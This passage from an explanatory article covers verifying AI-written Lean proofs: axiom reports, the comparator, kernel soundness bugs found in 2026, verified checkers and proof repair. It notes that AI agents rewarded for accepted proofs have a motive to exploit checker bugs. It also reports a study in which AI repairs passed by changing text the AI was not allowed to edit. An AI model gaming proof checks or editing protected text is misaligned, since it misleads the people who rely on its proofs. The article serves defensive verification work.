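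The security company Trail of Bits demonstrated the danger with a bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026). The axiom report listed the three standard axioms and a fourth, `flt._native.native_decide.ax_1_1`, so anyone who read it would have seen that the proof depended on the compiler. Lean's developers consider native evaluation generally trustworthy inside well-tested tactics, but independent checkers can't confirm such proofs because they don't have Lean's compiler.

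For a verified program, `implemented_by` is a risk even if no proof uses native evaluation. If the supplier attaches it to `aiSort`, the kernel checks the definition of `aiSort`, but the compiled program runs the replacement code, and the axiom report stays the same. The buyer should search the supplier's code for `implemented_by` and for `extern`, which substitutes code from another language.

### Compare the proof with a statement fixed in advance

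A clean axiom report doesn't show that the theorem means what it appears to mean. Lean lets authors change its notation, so a dishonest author can "prove" Buzzard's false version of Fermat's theorem:

```
macro_rules | `($a ≠ $b) => `(True)

theorem flt : ∀ n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → ∀ a b c : ℕ, a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n :=
  fun _ _ _ _ _ => trivial
```

The first line makes Lean read every "x ≠ y" as "true". The theorem then states only that if n is at least 3, "true" holds. The proof is valid and uses no axioms. In a large project, that line could be in any of hundreds of imported files.

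Lean's *comparator* is a tool for catching such tricks. The buyer writes a *challenge*, a file that contains the statement and its definitions, with `sorry` in place of each proof. The supplier delivers a *solution* with the same theorems and actual proofs. For the sorting function, the challenge would contain the definition of `Sorts` and the outline from the previous section. The settings, in the format given in Reservoir's *Comparator*, would be

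```
{
  "challenge_module": "Challenge",
  "solution_module": "Solution",
  "theorem_names": ["aiSort_correct"],
  "definition_names": ["aiSort"],
  "permitted_axioms": ["propext", "Quot.sound", "Classical.choice"],
  "enable_nanoda": true
}
```

The comparator builds both files in a sandbox and exports the results as plain data. It then checks that the two statements and every definition they use match, that the proof uses only the permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts the proof. The last setting adds nanoda, an independent checker. The fake theorem above fails because the challenge contains a real "≠" where the solution has "true". A solution that adds the assumption that the list has no duplicates also fails.

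The buyer must not build the supplier's code on the machine that will run the comparator before running it. Malicious code could alter the challenge during that build, and the comparator would then check the proof against the wrong statement. A buyer who wants to try the code first should use a separate machine and throw away the result.

The entry `definition_names` lists what the supplier may define freely, which here is the program. The comparator checks the type of each such definition but not whether it is what the buyer intended. In an example from the package's documentation, the challenge is to decide whether the Riemann hypothesis is true. The solver has to define a proposition `ChallengeSolution` and prove it equivalent to the hypothesis. The intended answer is "true" or "false", but a solver can define `ChallengeSolution` as the Riemann hypothesis, which makes the proof trivial.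 This freedom is harmless in the sorting challenge because `Sorts` determines the output for every list, but it would not be harmless with the weaker `InOrder`.

A challenge is only useful if the proof's recipient has written it or read it closely. A participant on Lean Zulip, the Lean community's forum, called generating challenges automatically from an AI's output "an easy trap". OpenAI's repository contains a ready-made challenge for the paper on Lech's conjecture, but the theorem in it is Corollary 5.4, so a solution can pass without proving the conjecture.

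A mismatch can have an innocent cause. Users in a Lean Zulip discussion (2025) noted that tools of this kind sometimes reject harmless differences, and that the same text in two files can produce different formal statements. The buyer should look at the reported difference before accusing anyone.

Faster tools give weaker protection. Axiom's *verify proof* also compares a proof with a given statement, but its documentation warns that a creative adversary can make an invalid proof appear valid. The documentation refers users with untrusted code to slower tools that run proofs in isolation.

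### Recheck the proof with other kernels

`lean4checker` is usually enough for an honest project. It rechecks the stored proofs with Lean's kernel, which catches theorems that a faulty or malicious tactic added without a kernel check. However, it doesn't validate the format of the stored files, so a determined attacker can defeat the check with a corrupted file.

For untrusted proofs, Lean's developers recommend running the comparator with the option `--paranoid`, which checks the proof with several independently written kernels. If one kernel rejects the proof, either the proof or a kernel is at fault, and the buyer should not accept the delivery until it is known which. If all of them accept it, the theorem could be false only if every kernel had a fault, though *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576* reports a false proof that also passed a week-old version of nanoda.

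Artificial Wasteland's 26 files passed checks by six kernels. But when the site's AI agents compared its pages with the Lean statements, they corrected 13 sentences that claimed more than the files proved. These are small proofs on a little-known site, but the known gaps in the OpenAI manuscripts are also between what the paper claims and what the Lean file states.

The LessWrong post *can you hear the shape of a lean soundness bug* offers a bet that within a year somebody will publish a flawed AI-generated proof that passes the comparator, and that two experienced Lean programmers will need at least 48 hours to find the flaw. The flaw could be either a subtly wrong statement or a bug in Lean.

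### A checklist

| Step | To catch honest mistakes | To catch deliberate deception |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | read the main theorem and its definitions, and try examples such as zero | write the challenge yourself, or read every line of the supplier's |
| Build | use the Lean release that the supplier names, and read the warnings | build only in a sandbox, and never before running the comparator on the same machine |
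| Axioms | run `#print axioms` on the main theorem and look for `sorryAx` | have the comparator enforce a fixed list, without native evaluation |
| Kernel | run `lean4checker` | run the comparator with `--paranoid` |
| Program | test the compiled program on ordinary inputs | search the source for `implemented_by` and `extern`, and compile the program yourself |

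## Deciding how far to trust the kernel

A buyer who has read the statement and listed the axioms still doesn't know whether the proof exploits a fault in the kernel, which was Buzzard's fourth question. On the Xena blog, he describes two opposite views, and he thinks the truth is subtler than either. Some people think a proof with Lean code must be correct because that is how Lean works. Others reply that a check tells us little, because the kernel has already had one soundness bug and may have more, and because AI systems will cheat. In the summer of 2026, people and AI systems searched Lean's kernel for faults harder than ever before, and their findings make it easier to say who needs a second checker and what it protects against.

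### What is inside four kernels

HOL Light has the smallest kernel of the four main proof assistants. *Mathematics in the Age of the Turing Machine* (2013) puts it at 430 lines of code, and *Developments in Formal Proofs* (2014) at about 400. (The 671 lines given earlier for Debian's copy include comments.)

Lean's kernel is far larger, but the only figure is a rough one from a forum thread, *Trusted codebase size* (Dvořák and van Doorn, 2025). Van Doorn guessed 20,000 lines, warned that parts of his answer might be wrong, and added that the boundary between the kernel and the rest of Lean isn't sharp. He put the independent checkers nanoda and lean4lean at 6,000 to 8,000 lines each, including code that only prints results.

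Writers tend to describe the size of the other two kernels in words rather than numbers. Wiedijk (2014), in *response to Lasse Rempe-Gillen*, calls Rocq's kernel interesting and the work of very clever people, but "_not_ small". *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (2019) calls Isabelle's kernel small.

| Proof assistant | Size of the kernel | Data types and recursion |
|---|---|---|
| HOL Light | about 430 lines | outside the kernel, built from its rules |
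| Isabelle | small | outside the kernel, built from its rules |
| Rocq | large | inside the kernel |
| Lean | roughly 20,000 lines | inside the kernel |

The last column explains much of the difference in size. When an Isabelle user defines a new kind of tree, a tool outside the kernel constructs it from simpler things and proves that it behaves like a tree. If the tool has a bug, the kernel rejects the proof and the user gets an error message. In Lean, the kernel itself accepts the definition and generates the tree's *recursor*, the rule for defining functions on it and proving things about it, so a bug in that code can produce a false theorem.

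### Why a line count misleads

Programs that check the same logic can differ greatly in length. Appel and colleagues list three checkers for proofs in the HOL family. The core of one has about 530 lines and the kernel of another has about 750, while the third, written to be faster, has 10,917 lines in all. Their own checker has 803 lines, of which 428 read the proof file and only 167 check types.

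A count also leaves out the code that the kernel calls. HOL Light calculates with numbers by applying its rules to their binary digits, which is slow but adds nothing to the trusted base. Lean's kernel passes large numbers to GMP, a widely used arithmetic library. *Lean 4.33.1* (2026), the Lean Language Reference's release notes for an August version, reports that GMP versions before 6.3.0 have bugs that can, in rare cases, make Lean accept wrong results. The portable Linux releases of Lean had been using GMP 6.1.2.

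The same notes describe a fault in Lean's runtime, on which the kernel also depends. The runtime counts the references to each object and frees the object's memory when the count reaches zero. The count is 32 bits, so enough references to one object could make it overflow. The runtime would then free memory that the kernel was still using, and an attacker could use this to produce a proof of `False`, a proposition that should have no proof. The attack needed at least 18 GB of available memory, which is consistent with a count that overflows at 2³¹, since that many eight-byte references take up about 17 GB. The fault was outside the kernel's 20,000 lines, so reviewing them would not have found it.

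The compiler could also be faulty or even malicious. Appel and colleagues suggest compiling a checker with several compilers and running each resulting program on the same proof. Their own checker compiles to only 3,900 machine instructions, few enough for a patient person to read instead, which would be impossible for Lean.

Finally, a kernel can implement its logic correctly and still accept false theorems if the logic is inconsistent. *Touring the MetaCoq Project* (2021), on verifying Rocq in Rocq, therefore separates the theory one has to trust from the code that implements it. Lean's theory is consistent exactly if ordinary set theory remains consistent when one adds the assumption that there are infinitely many *inaccessible cardinals*, infinite sizes that set theory's usual operations can't reach from below. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) proves the stronger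 result that a formula about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers has a proof in Lean exactly if it has one in that extended set theory.

Isabelle's higher-order logic needs much weaker assumptions, but it extends the textbook version. According to *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of verified software, Kunčar and Popescu had to prove separately that these extensions don't make the logic inconsistent.

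### The Collatz "disproof"

Starting with any positive whole number, you halve it if it is even, or triple it and add one if it is odd, then repeat with the result. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The Collatz conjecture is that every starting number eventually leads to 1, and nobody has found an exception.

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the conjecture, written with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that it exploited a missing check for *nested* data types, which contain themselves inside another type. Here is a harmless one:

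```
structure Tagged (tag : Nat) (α : Type) where
  value : α

inductive Chain where
  | stop
  | link (next : Tagged 7 Chain)
```

A `Chain` either stops or links to another `Chain`, wrapped in a `Tagged` value with the tag 7. To handle this, Lean's kernel makes an auxiliary copy of `Tagged` for `Chain`. The tag doesn't appear in any field of `Tagged`, so it disappears from the copy, and the kernel checked only the copy. An attacker could replace the 7 with an expression that made no sense and use it to build a proof of `False`.

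Nobody could do this by accident, because the part of Lean that translates the user's text would have rejected the expression. The attacker had to write a program that sent the definition straight to the kernel.

nanoda did check that position. But it had an unrelated fault in how it checked *projections*, expressions that take one field out of a record. A projection names the type of the record, and nanoda didn't verify the name. The disproof put a faulty projection in exactly the place that Lean's kernel skipped, so each checker missed it for its own reason. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda fault, and its repair came a week before anyone reported Lean's. Kumar believes that the timing was a coincidence, but can't rule out that the AI had seen Chen's report.

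Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False` and reported it on 28 July. Lean's developers wrote a fix within an hour and released it the same day. The kernel now checks the arguments that disappear from the copy, and a later change makes it reject more kinds of irregular nested definition. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the comparator gave no protection by itself, because the false proof still passed when it was exported and rechecked with the same kernel.

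Some people suggested preventing users from sending definitions directly to the kernel. De Moura rejects this because an attacker could also write the compiled proof files by hand or alter the computer's memory, so the kernel has to refuse bad input wherever it comes from.

### The bug hunt

Kumar's was the second kernel fault found that month. Patrick Hulin had found the first a few days earlier with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), an attacker could exploit Hulin's fault only from a program running in the same process as the kernel, where there were already more direct ways to cheat.

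Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then searched the kernel with an AI specialised in cybersecurity and found six more programming mistakes. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists twelve changes to the kernel, including the fixes for these six. Five of the changes repaired soundness bugs and one a possible soundness bug. The other six fixed lesser mistakes or added precautions. Only two of the bugs, Kumar's and one of Selsam's, could fool someone who rechecked the exported proof in a separate process.

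Two more soundness bugs followed in August. The first concerned how the kernel tests whether two expressions are equal. The test never accepts unequal expressions, but it sometimes fails to recognise equal ones. To save time, the kernel stored earlier results and combined them, so if it had found that a equals b and b equals c, it would accept that a equals c. If it had compared a and c first, it might have rejected them. Either result is acceptable on its own, but the kernel could produce both during one check, and an OpenAI agent used the contradiction to make a recursor whose type didn't match what it computed. The repaired kernel reuses a result only for the exact comparison that produced it.

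The second bug was in the safeguard that prevents data from being extracted from proofs of propositions. Lean needs this safeguard because it treats all proofs of the same proposition as equal. One proof that there is a number less than 5 may use 3 and another may use 4, so if the number could be extracted, one could derive 3 = 4. When the kernel couldn't determine whether something was a proposition, it treated it as not being one instead of raising an error, so an attacker could get past the safeguard. Lean's *Test "rec-of-subst-prop"* preserves one false proof of this kind, also generated with OpenAI's models. Its only axiom is `propext`, one of the standard three, so an axiom report would have looked normal.

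That makes seven soundness bugs in the kernel's own code within about a month. Appel and colleagues cite a rate of one security bug per 3,000 lines for early web browsers, which would mean about seven in 20,000 lines. The match is partly luck, and nobody knows how many bugs remain, but it suggests that the line count was a reasonable warning.

The fault that Trail of Bits reported in September was outside the kernel. The company was testing a new code-review method with GPT-5.6 when it found that one of Lean's functions for extracting part of a string didn't match its logical definition once compiled. If asked for a one-byte piece at an enormously distant position, the function should return the empty string according to its definition, but the compiled version returned the whole original string. The bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem described earlier, which could be detected from its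 axiom report, used the definition to show that the piece was empty and native evaluation to show that it wasn't. Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory fault about three hours after the report and removed the remaining mismatch within five days.

### Paulson against stored proofs

Paulson, who has worked on proof assistants since the time of LCF, responded to the Collatz affair within days. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he makes two arguments, one about the logic and one about stored proofs.

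Paulson first argues that designers should assume very little and derive the rest. He borrows Bertrand Russell's remark that postulating what we want has the advantages of theft over honest toil. In set theory or higher-order logic, one can construct recursive data types as the smallest sets closed under certain operations, then prove by induction on a suitable ordering that recursive functions on them exist. Paulson admits that this is like breaking rocks, but it has to be done only once and stays outside the kernel. Lean's kernel handles nested data types itself, and the Collatz bug was in that part of it. Paulson says that several soundness bugs in Rocq likewise came from pattern matching and recursive functions in its kernel.

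The second argument is that storing proofs for a separate checker wastes memory. Paulson knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed, and in the Collatz case nanoda also accepted the faulty proof. He even thinks that storing proofs caused the failure, because only the logics that store them seem to need everything in the kernel.

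De Moura draws the opposite lesson about stored proofs. He had defended them in his March 2026 essay "Who Watches the Provers?", which Paulson cites for the idea that a stored proof is a certificate that others can check. In the postmortem he adds that a stored proof lets the kernel run in a separate process, away from any program the proof's author wrote. He also points out that the Collatz disproof needed two distinct bugs in two checkers, and that nanoda caught the six other mistakes that Selsam's AI had found by then.

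The release notes allow a fuller comparison:

| Fault in Lean | What nanoda did |
|---|---|
| Collatz: unchecked argument in a nested type | accepted the false proof until its own fault was fixed |
| Selsam's six mistakes in July | caught all six |
| Inconsistent answers about equality | caught both exploits |
| Failure to recognise propositions | accepted the false proof |
| Overflowing reference count | not affected, since it doesn't use Lean's runtime |

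This record is evidence against Paulson's claim about independent checkers, though weaker evidence than de Moura's "all of them" suggests. Rerunning Lean's own kernel on the exported proof in a separate process is enough to catch five of Selsam's six mistakes, without a second kernel. But a different kernel helps with the sixth mistake, the two equality exploits and the reference count, where a second run of the same kernel may not. Paulson wrote before the August cases came to light.

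His observation was also weaker evidence than it looks. Until 2026 hardly anyone attacked a proof assistant on purpose, and honest proofs rarely run into soundness bugs, so a second checker had almost nothing to catch. Similarly, Appel and colleagues wrote their proofs in Twelf and in several years never saw it accept an invalid one, but they note that they hadn't tested it the way an adversary would.

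Paulson's argument about the logic is stronger. Every bug that could fool a separate check involved a feature that HOL Light's kernel lacks: nested types, levels of types, equality by computation, or the special treatment of propositions. He recommends HOL Light or its relative HOL4 to anyone who cares most about soundness. He acknowledges that Isabelle has also had soundness bugs, more than those two but still few. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the number of known bugs depends on how hard people have looked, and OpenAI's AI was looking at Lean.

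A designer can have both a small kernel and a second checker. HOL Light, for example, has a tiny logic and an add-on that exports its proofs so that another program can check them. A tool for Lean suggests that Paulson's honest toil is possible there too. Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers, wrote a program that rebuilds any Lean data type from five very simple ones and proves that the result behaves as it should, and it caught both of the equality exploits.

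### Verified kernels

In 2003, Appel and colleagues considered proving their proof checker correct to guard against bugs in it. Another checker would have to check that proof, and theirs was already about as small as a checker can be, so the proof would rest on a larger trusted base than the checker itself. They still thought such a proof could give people more reason to trust the base they already had.

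By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent logic of this strength also can't prove its own consistency, so any proof of its consistency has to assume something stronger. When researchers verified HOL Light's kernel in HOL Light itself, they added an assumption about a large cardinal. According to *Developments in Formal Proofs*, they built a model of the logic, then translated the kernel's OCaml source code into the logic and proved that the code follows the rules. Others translated the correctness proof into two related systems and checked it again there.

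Candle is a version of HOL Light built on CakeML, a verified compiler for a dialect of ML, and its correctness theorem extends to the machine code. Paulson calls it "the ultimate" choice for soundness.

Lean's logic is richer, which makes the work harder. Mario Carneiro's *lean4lean* is a Lean checker written in Lean. It comes with a formal description of Lean's logic and an unfinished proof that the checker follows it. *Lean4Lean* (2024) reports one soundness bug that the work had exposed. But in July 2026 the proof of consistency didn't yet cover data types, and Carneiro had copied the code that handles them from the official kernel, so lean4lean had the Collatz bug too. De Moura thinks Carneiro would have found the bug when he tried to finish the proof.

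Breitner didn't want to wait, so on 30 July, while on leave, he asked Claude for a checker that would justify each of its steps in a small, separate system for set theory, he writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026). Such a *verifying* checker proves, for each theorem it accepts, that it was right to accept it, much as the seL4 team's tool proves each compiled binary correct. Breitner's checker handled a good part of Mathlib within weeks, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow, and he gave it up. The program that rebuilds data types came out of this work.

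His next attempt, *con-leche*, is a *verified* checker, with one proof that covers every theorem it will ever accept. Claude wrote the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. De Moura (2026) states the theorem in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*: any collection of definitions and theorems that con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. In the model, each type is a set and its values are the members. Proofs are values too, and `False` is the empty set, which has no members, so con-leche can never accept a proof of `False`.

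A checker that rejected everything would also satisfy this theorem, but tests show that con-leche accepts all of Mathlib. It takes about 100 seconds on eight threads and executes 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel.

The theorem also assumes that the set theory behind the model is consistent. Lean's official kernel checked the proof, so a fault in that kernel could undermine the result, but only if the proof of con-leche relied on it. Anyone can also check the same proof with nanoda. The more practical gap is that con-leche is a Lean program, so it depends on Lean's compiler and runtime. Its proof cannot rule out faults there, such as the overflowing reference count.

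To address that gap, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into a Rust program, *con-ron*. He then used Aeneas, the tool described earlier for verifying Rust in Lean, to prove that the translation follows the same checking algorithm. Running both checkers follows the old advice to use several compilers, since Rust's runtime is very unlikely to share a fault with Lean's. A false proof that con-leche accepts because of such a fault should therefore fail in con-ron.

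| Checker | What its developers have proved | What users still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Candle | HOL Light's logic and its implementation, down to machine code | the stronger assumptions behind the proof, and the hardware |
| lean4lean | that parts of the checker follow Lean's logic | the unfinished parts, and Lean's compiler and runtime |
| con-leche | that everything it accepts has a model in set theory | the consistency of set theory, and Lean's compiler and runtime |
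| con-ron | that it follows con-leche's algorithm | the consistency of set theory, Aeneas, and Rust's compiler and runtime |

In October de Moura expected the lean4lean proof within a few months. By early December Breitner had heard rumours that AI had finished the theory, but nobody had published it. The proof would be useful even in addition to con-leche's, because lean4lean follows the official kernel closely, so a proof about one is good evidence about the other.

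### The Riemann hypothesis

In November 2026 Alpöge published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers. According to Breitner, the people who rushed to check it used the new checker, con-leche.

They had good reason not to rely on the official kernel alone. Less than four months earlier, it had accepted an AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture. A sceptic who heard that Lean had accepted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis could fairly ask whether the kernel was wrong again. If a verified checker accepts the proof, the sceptic has to claim something much less likely, such as an inconsistency in set theory or a fault in the compiler or runtime that the proof triggers. The Riemann hypothesis also has an equivalent form that is purely about whole numbers, so by Bresolin and Mamino's theorem, Lean can prove that form only if the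 extended set theory can too.

### How many checkers to use

More checkers help only as far as they fail for different reasons. Suppose there is a probability c that all of them share some fault that a given false proof exploits. Otherwise, each accepts the proof with probability q, independently of the rest. The chance that k checkers all accept it is

c + (1 − c)qᵏ.

Suppose, with invented figures, that q is 1 in 100 and c is 1 in 1,000. One checker then accepts the false proof about 1.1% of the time, and two accept it 0.11% of the time. A third lowers this only to 0.10%, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the shared fault. After the second checker, finding one that shares less with the others is better than simply adding another.

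It is fairly clear which parts the available checkers share. lean4lean uses the official kernel's runtime and copies its treatment of data types. con-leche also uses that runtime, but has its own proof of consistency. con-ron uses con-leche's algorithm on a different runtime. nanoda has its own code, written in Rust, and no proof. The official kernel and nanoda therefore make a good pair, and con-ron is a good third checker.

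The other consideration is whether a person or an AI might have been looking for a fault. Someone writing ordinary Lean would not have run into the Collatz bug or any of the mistakes that Selsam's AI found in July. Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to, only publicity stunts that made it look that way. This is reassuring for now, but agents have a motive to exploit such bugs whenever their reward depends on an accepted proof, and they are now very good at finding them.

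A reasonable rule is to match the checkers to the author and to the harm that a false theorem could do:

| Use | Checkers |
|---|---|
| Your own work in progress | Lean's kernel, as it runs in the editor |
| A finished proof by someone you trust | Lean's kernel again, on the exported proof in a separate process |
| An unreviewed proof from an AI or a stranger | the same, plus nanoda or con-ron |
| A famous problem, or software that could injure people or attract attackers | every kernel that ships with Lean, including both con-leche and con-ron |

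Since version 4.35.0, the command `lake check` carries out the procedure in the second row in a sandbox. With `--paranoid`, it also runs nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron, plus a version of the official kernel that stops when it detects corrupted memory. For a project the size of Mathlib or smaller, the extra checks take so little compute that there is little reason to stop at the third row.

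The versions of the checkers matter as much as the number. One version of nanoda accepted the Collatz disproof and a version from a week later didn't, so the checkers should be up to date at the time of the check. Anyone who depends on a proof for years should also keep the exported file and, whenever Lean's developers announce a soundness bug, run it through the repaired kernels to find out whether the proof exploited the bug.

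## What a long proof costs its users

People have four reasons to want a short proof: it is easier to believe, easier to understand, faster to check, and less work to repair when the program or a library changes. A kernel largely takes care of belief, because a proof's length barely affects how far one can rely on the kernel's verdict. It helps less with the rest:

| Reason | What the kernel does | What remains |
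|---|---|---|
| Belief | checks every step | a person has to read the statement |
| Understanding | nothing | somebody has to explain the proof |
| Checking time | replaces reviewers with a computer | time and memory, which grow with the proof |
| Repair | shows which proofs no longer work | a person or an AI has to fix them |

Users save a great deal of effort when they don't have to rely on reviewers to believe a proof. Andrew Wiles presented his first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993. Anthropic recounts that several mathematicians had been checking it for two months when a reviewer's question exposed a critical gap, which took about a year to repair. In a formal version, the kernel would have rejected the proof at the missing step.

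### Short statements with long proofs

Users can't simply insist on short proofs, because some short provable statements have only long ones. In logics expressive enough for ordinary mathematics, no function f that a program can compute, such as 1,000n or 2ⁿ, guarantees that every provable statement of n symbols has a proof of fewer than f(n) symbols.

Calude and Staiger (2022), in *Long and short proofs*, show that no such function exists for any consistent theory that includes enough arithmetic and whose proofs a program can check. Suppose there were one. A program could then do the following with any statement:

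1. Count its symbols, n, and compute f(n).
2. List every string of fewer than f(n) symbols. There are only finitely many.
3. Check whether any of these strings is a proof of the statement.
4. Answer "provable" if one is, and "not provable" otherwise.

The search might take longer than the age of the universe, but it would always end. The answer "not provable" would be right, because any provable statement would have a proof on the list. So the program would decide, for every statement, whether it has a proof.

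No program can do that. If a computer program stops, a record of its steps proves that it stops. If it runs forever, a theory that proves only true statements can't prove that it stops. Deciding which statements have proofs would therefore also decide which programs stop, and that is the halting problem, which no program can solve. (Calude and Staiger use Gödel's first incompleteness theorem instead, so they need to assume only that the theory is consistent.)

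The result applies to ordinary set theory and to the logics of Lean and HOL Light. It doesn't apply to some weaker theories, such as the arithmetic of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication, where a program can decide every statement.

*Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs* (Buss, 2021) gives explicit examples of short sentences with very long proofs. Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of the natural numbers, can prove the sentence "Peano arithmetic has no proof of a contradiction with fewer than n symbols" for any particular n. The proof needs at least a constant times n/(log n)² symbols. If n is 10¹⁰⁰, the sentence fits on one line, but the proof needs something like 10⁹⁵ symbols, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

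A stronger theory can prove the same sentence briefly by first proving that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Gödel announced in 1936 that a stronger theory can shorten some proofs by more than any computable function. But a user who accepts stronger axioms to get a shorter proof enlarges the trusted base.

Software requirements can be just as hard to prove. According to Calude and Staiger, some sentences of the form "this program never stops on this input" have proofs as long as those of the hardest theorems. "The server never shuts down by itself" is a requirement of this kind. The theorem doesn't establish how often such cases occur in practice, but Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009), in *Social processes, program verification and all that*, see no reason to expect shorter proofs for theorems that people find interesting.

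### Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines

The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line of Lean, and its only complete Lean proof takes about 13 million lines. Nobody has shown that a much shorter proof is impossible, but mathematicians spent more than 350 years looking for one. Wiles's published proof is 129 pages long and relies on a large body of earlier work, most of which nobody had formalised.

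Tianyi Peng, an Anthropic researcher whose group at Columbia University builds formalisation tools, wanted to see how far Claude could get. The first attempts failed. After some early success, the AI agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The work from those attempts still makes up about 7% of the final proof, not counting boilerplate.

Peng then moved the agents to Prove2Me, a platform he and his Columbia colleagues had designed. It keeps a graph of theorem statements that shows which theorems depend on which, so an agent can see what to prove next. Each statement has a description in English so other agents can find and reuse it. Statements and proofs are in separate files, which makes compilation faster.

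Dozens of agents finished the proof in 11 days, following Darmon, Diamond and Taylor's simplified version of Wiles's argument. They proved about 30,300 theorems and used 29,500 of them. Peng's mathematical input was occasional instructions about priorities, such as asking for a theorem of Mazur's soon. The model, an internal one roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1, produced about six billion tokens, or pieces of text. That is about 460 per line of the proof, so most of the output was probably reasoning and failed attempts.

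Anthropic made three checks besides the one with nanoda described earlier. Lean's own kernel accepted the proof, the axiom report listed only the three standard axioms, and a comparator confirmed that the theorem matches the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem in Mathlib.

Kevin Buzzard, who leads a project to formalise the theorem by hand, also compiled the proof. According to the Xena blog, he had to borrow a 96-core machine with 500 GB of memory to do so.

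Length therefore affects belief indirectly, because few people own a computer that can build this proof and most have to rely on somebody else's report that it passed. They are still better off than they were with Wiles's proof, since renting a large computer is much easier than learning the mathematics.

### Rechecking at this scale

Anthropic called its proof the largest ever constructed in Lean, but other projects are already larger:

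| Project | Proof assistant | Millions of lines |
|---|---|---|
| Mathlib, 2025 | Lean | 1.9 |
| Mathlib, October 2026 | Lean | 2.5 |
| Tau Ceti, an AI-written library, October 2026 | Lean | over 3 |
| Mizar Mathematical Library, 2025 | Mizar | 3.7 |
| Archive of Formal Proofs, 2025 | Isabelle | 4.8 |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | Lean | 13 |
| Classification of finite simple groups | Lean | 43.1 |
| General Courtade–Kumar theorem | Lean | over 50 |

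The 2025 figures come from *Growing Mathlib* (Baanen, Ballard and colleagues, 2025). Most of the later ones come from de Moura, who also says that members of the Lean community are proposing libraries of more than a billion lines.

The verified checker con-leche takes about 100 seconds to check Mathlib. If the time grew in proportion to the number of lines, it would need about nine minutes for the Fermat proof and 11 hours for a billion lines, so processor time alone wouldn't prevent such checks. But de Moura warns that the present way of using external checkers doesn't scale to projects of this size. He wants a more compact binary format for exported proofs, and *incremental* checking, which would recheck only what has changed.

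Incremental checking is possible because a theorem normally depends on the statements of its lemmas, not on their proofs. If an engineer replaces a lemma's proof, the checker needs to check only the new proof, but if the engineer changes the lemma's statement, the checker must recheck every proof that uses the lemma.

Before an external checker can start, Lean has to build the project, which means running all its tactics. Traditionally, Lean could compile a file only after compiling everything it imported, so one slow file could delay many others. Mathlib's maintainers use a tool that finds unnecessary imports, and they measure build times after every change. A bot reports any measurement that rises or falls by 5% or more.

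### What industrial users ask for

In *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, an interview with Lorica (2026), de Moura stresses that users need to trust only the kernel, however large the rest of Lean is. On this account, a long proof places very little burden on them.

That is a good answer for somebody who accepts a finished program once, but most companies keep changing their programs. Asperti and colleagues quote the software consultant Martin Fowler, who writes that changes in requirements "are the norm" in business software. Amazon releases Cedar only with up-to-date proofs, so a broken proof delays the new version until somebody repairs it.

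A company therefore needs proofs that it can repair as fast as its programmers change the code. How hard that is depends on the change. Here are three changes to the function `larger`, whose proof splits the `if` into two cases and passes each to an arithmetic procedure:

| Change | The theorem | The old proof |
|---|---|---|
| `a > b` becomes `a ≥ b` | still true | still works |
| the body becomes `max a b` | still true | fails, because there is no `if` to split |
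| `a > b` becomes `a < b` | false | fails, as it should |

The second change only makes extra work for the user, because somebody has to rewrite the proof even though the program is still correct. In a large project, one such change can break hundreds of proofs.

Updates to the proof assistant or its libraries can break proofs even if the program stays the same. Baanen and colleagues report that most of the repairs are simple, such as replacing a theorem's old name with its new one. When Mathlib's contributors rename a theorem, they keep the old name working for several months, with a warning that gives the new one.

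They also try to make proofs less fragile. Some tactics, such as `simp`, simplify whatever they are given, and their results change as new simplification rules are added to the library. Others, such as `rw`, replace one exact expression with another. If a proof uses `simp` and then `rw`, a later version of `simp` may remove the expression that `rw` was meant to replace. Mathlib has a *linter*, a program that checks code for bad practices, that warns about this combination. Another linter makes authors mark where each case of a proof begins, so that they can see which case a failure is in.

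A project can avoid library updates by staying with one release of Lean and Mathlib. This suits a finished theorem, which stays proved. But the project then can't easily use newer results, and Baanen and colleagues warn that its authors may become unable to contribute their work back to Mathlib. A software project can't stop updating its proofs, because the existing proofs don't cover later changes such as security fixes.

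### Does cheap AI repair remove the cost?

AI can now do much of this work. *CAPRI* (Woodcock, Leite and colleagues, 2026) tested five ways of organising proof repair by language models, running each three times on each of 12 broken Isabelle proofs from four projects. Of the 180 runs, 138 produced valid repairs. The best arrangement, which let the model try again after an error, succeeded in 32 of 36 runs, and one that allowed only a single attempt succeeded in 22.

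Isabelle accepted six further repairs that were invalid because the AI had changed text it was not allowed to change. All six came from arrangements in which the AI could edit the whole file. When it could edit only the body of the proof, it succeeded in 29 of 36 runs, compared with 31 in the corresponding arrangement with full access. With only 12 proofs, that difference could easily be chance, so restricting the AI seems to make it little or no less successful.

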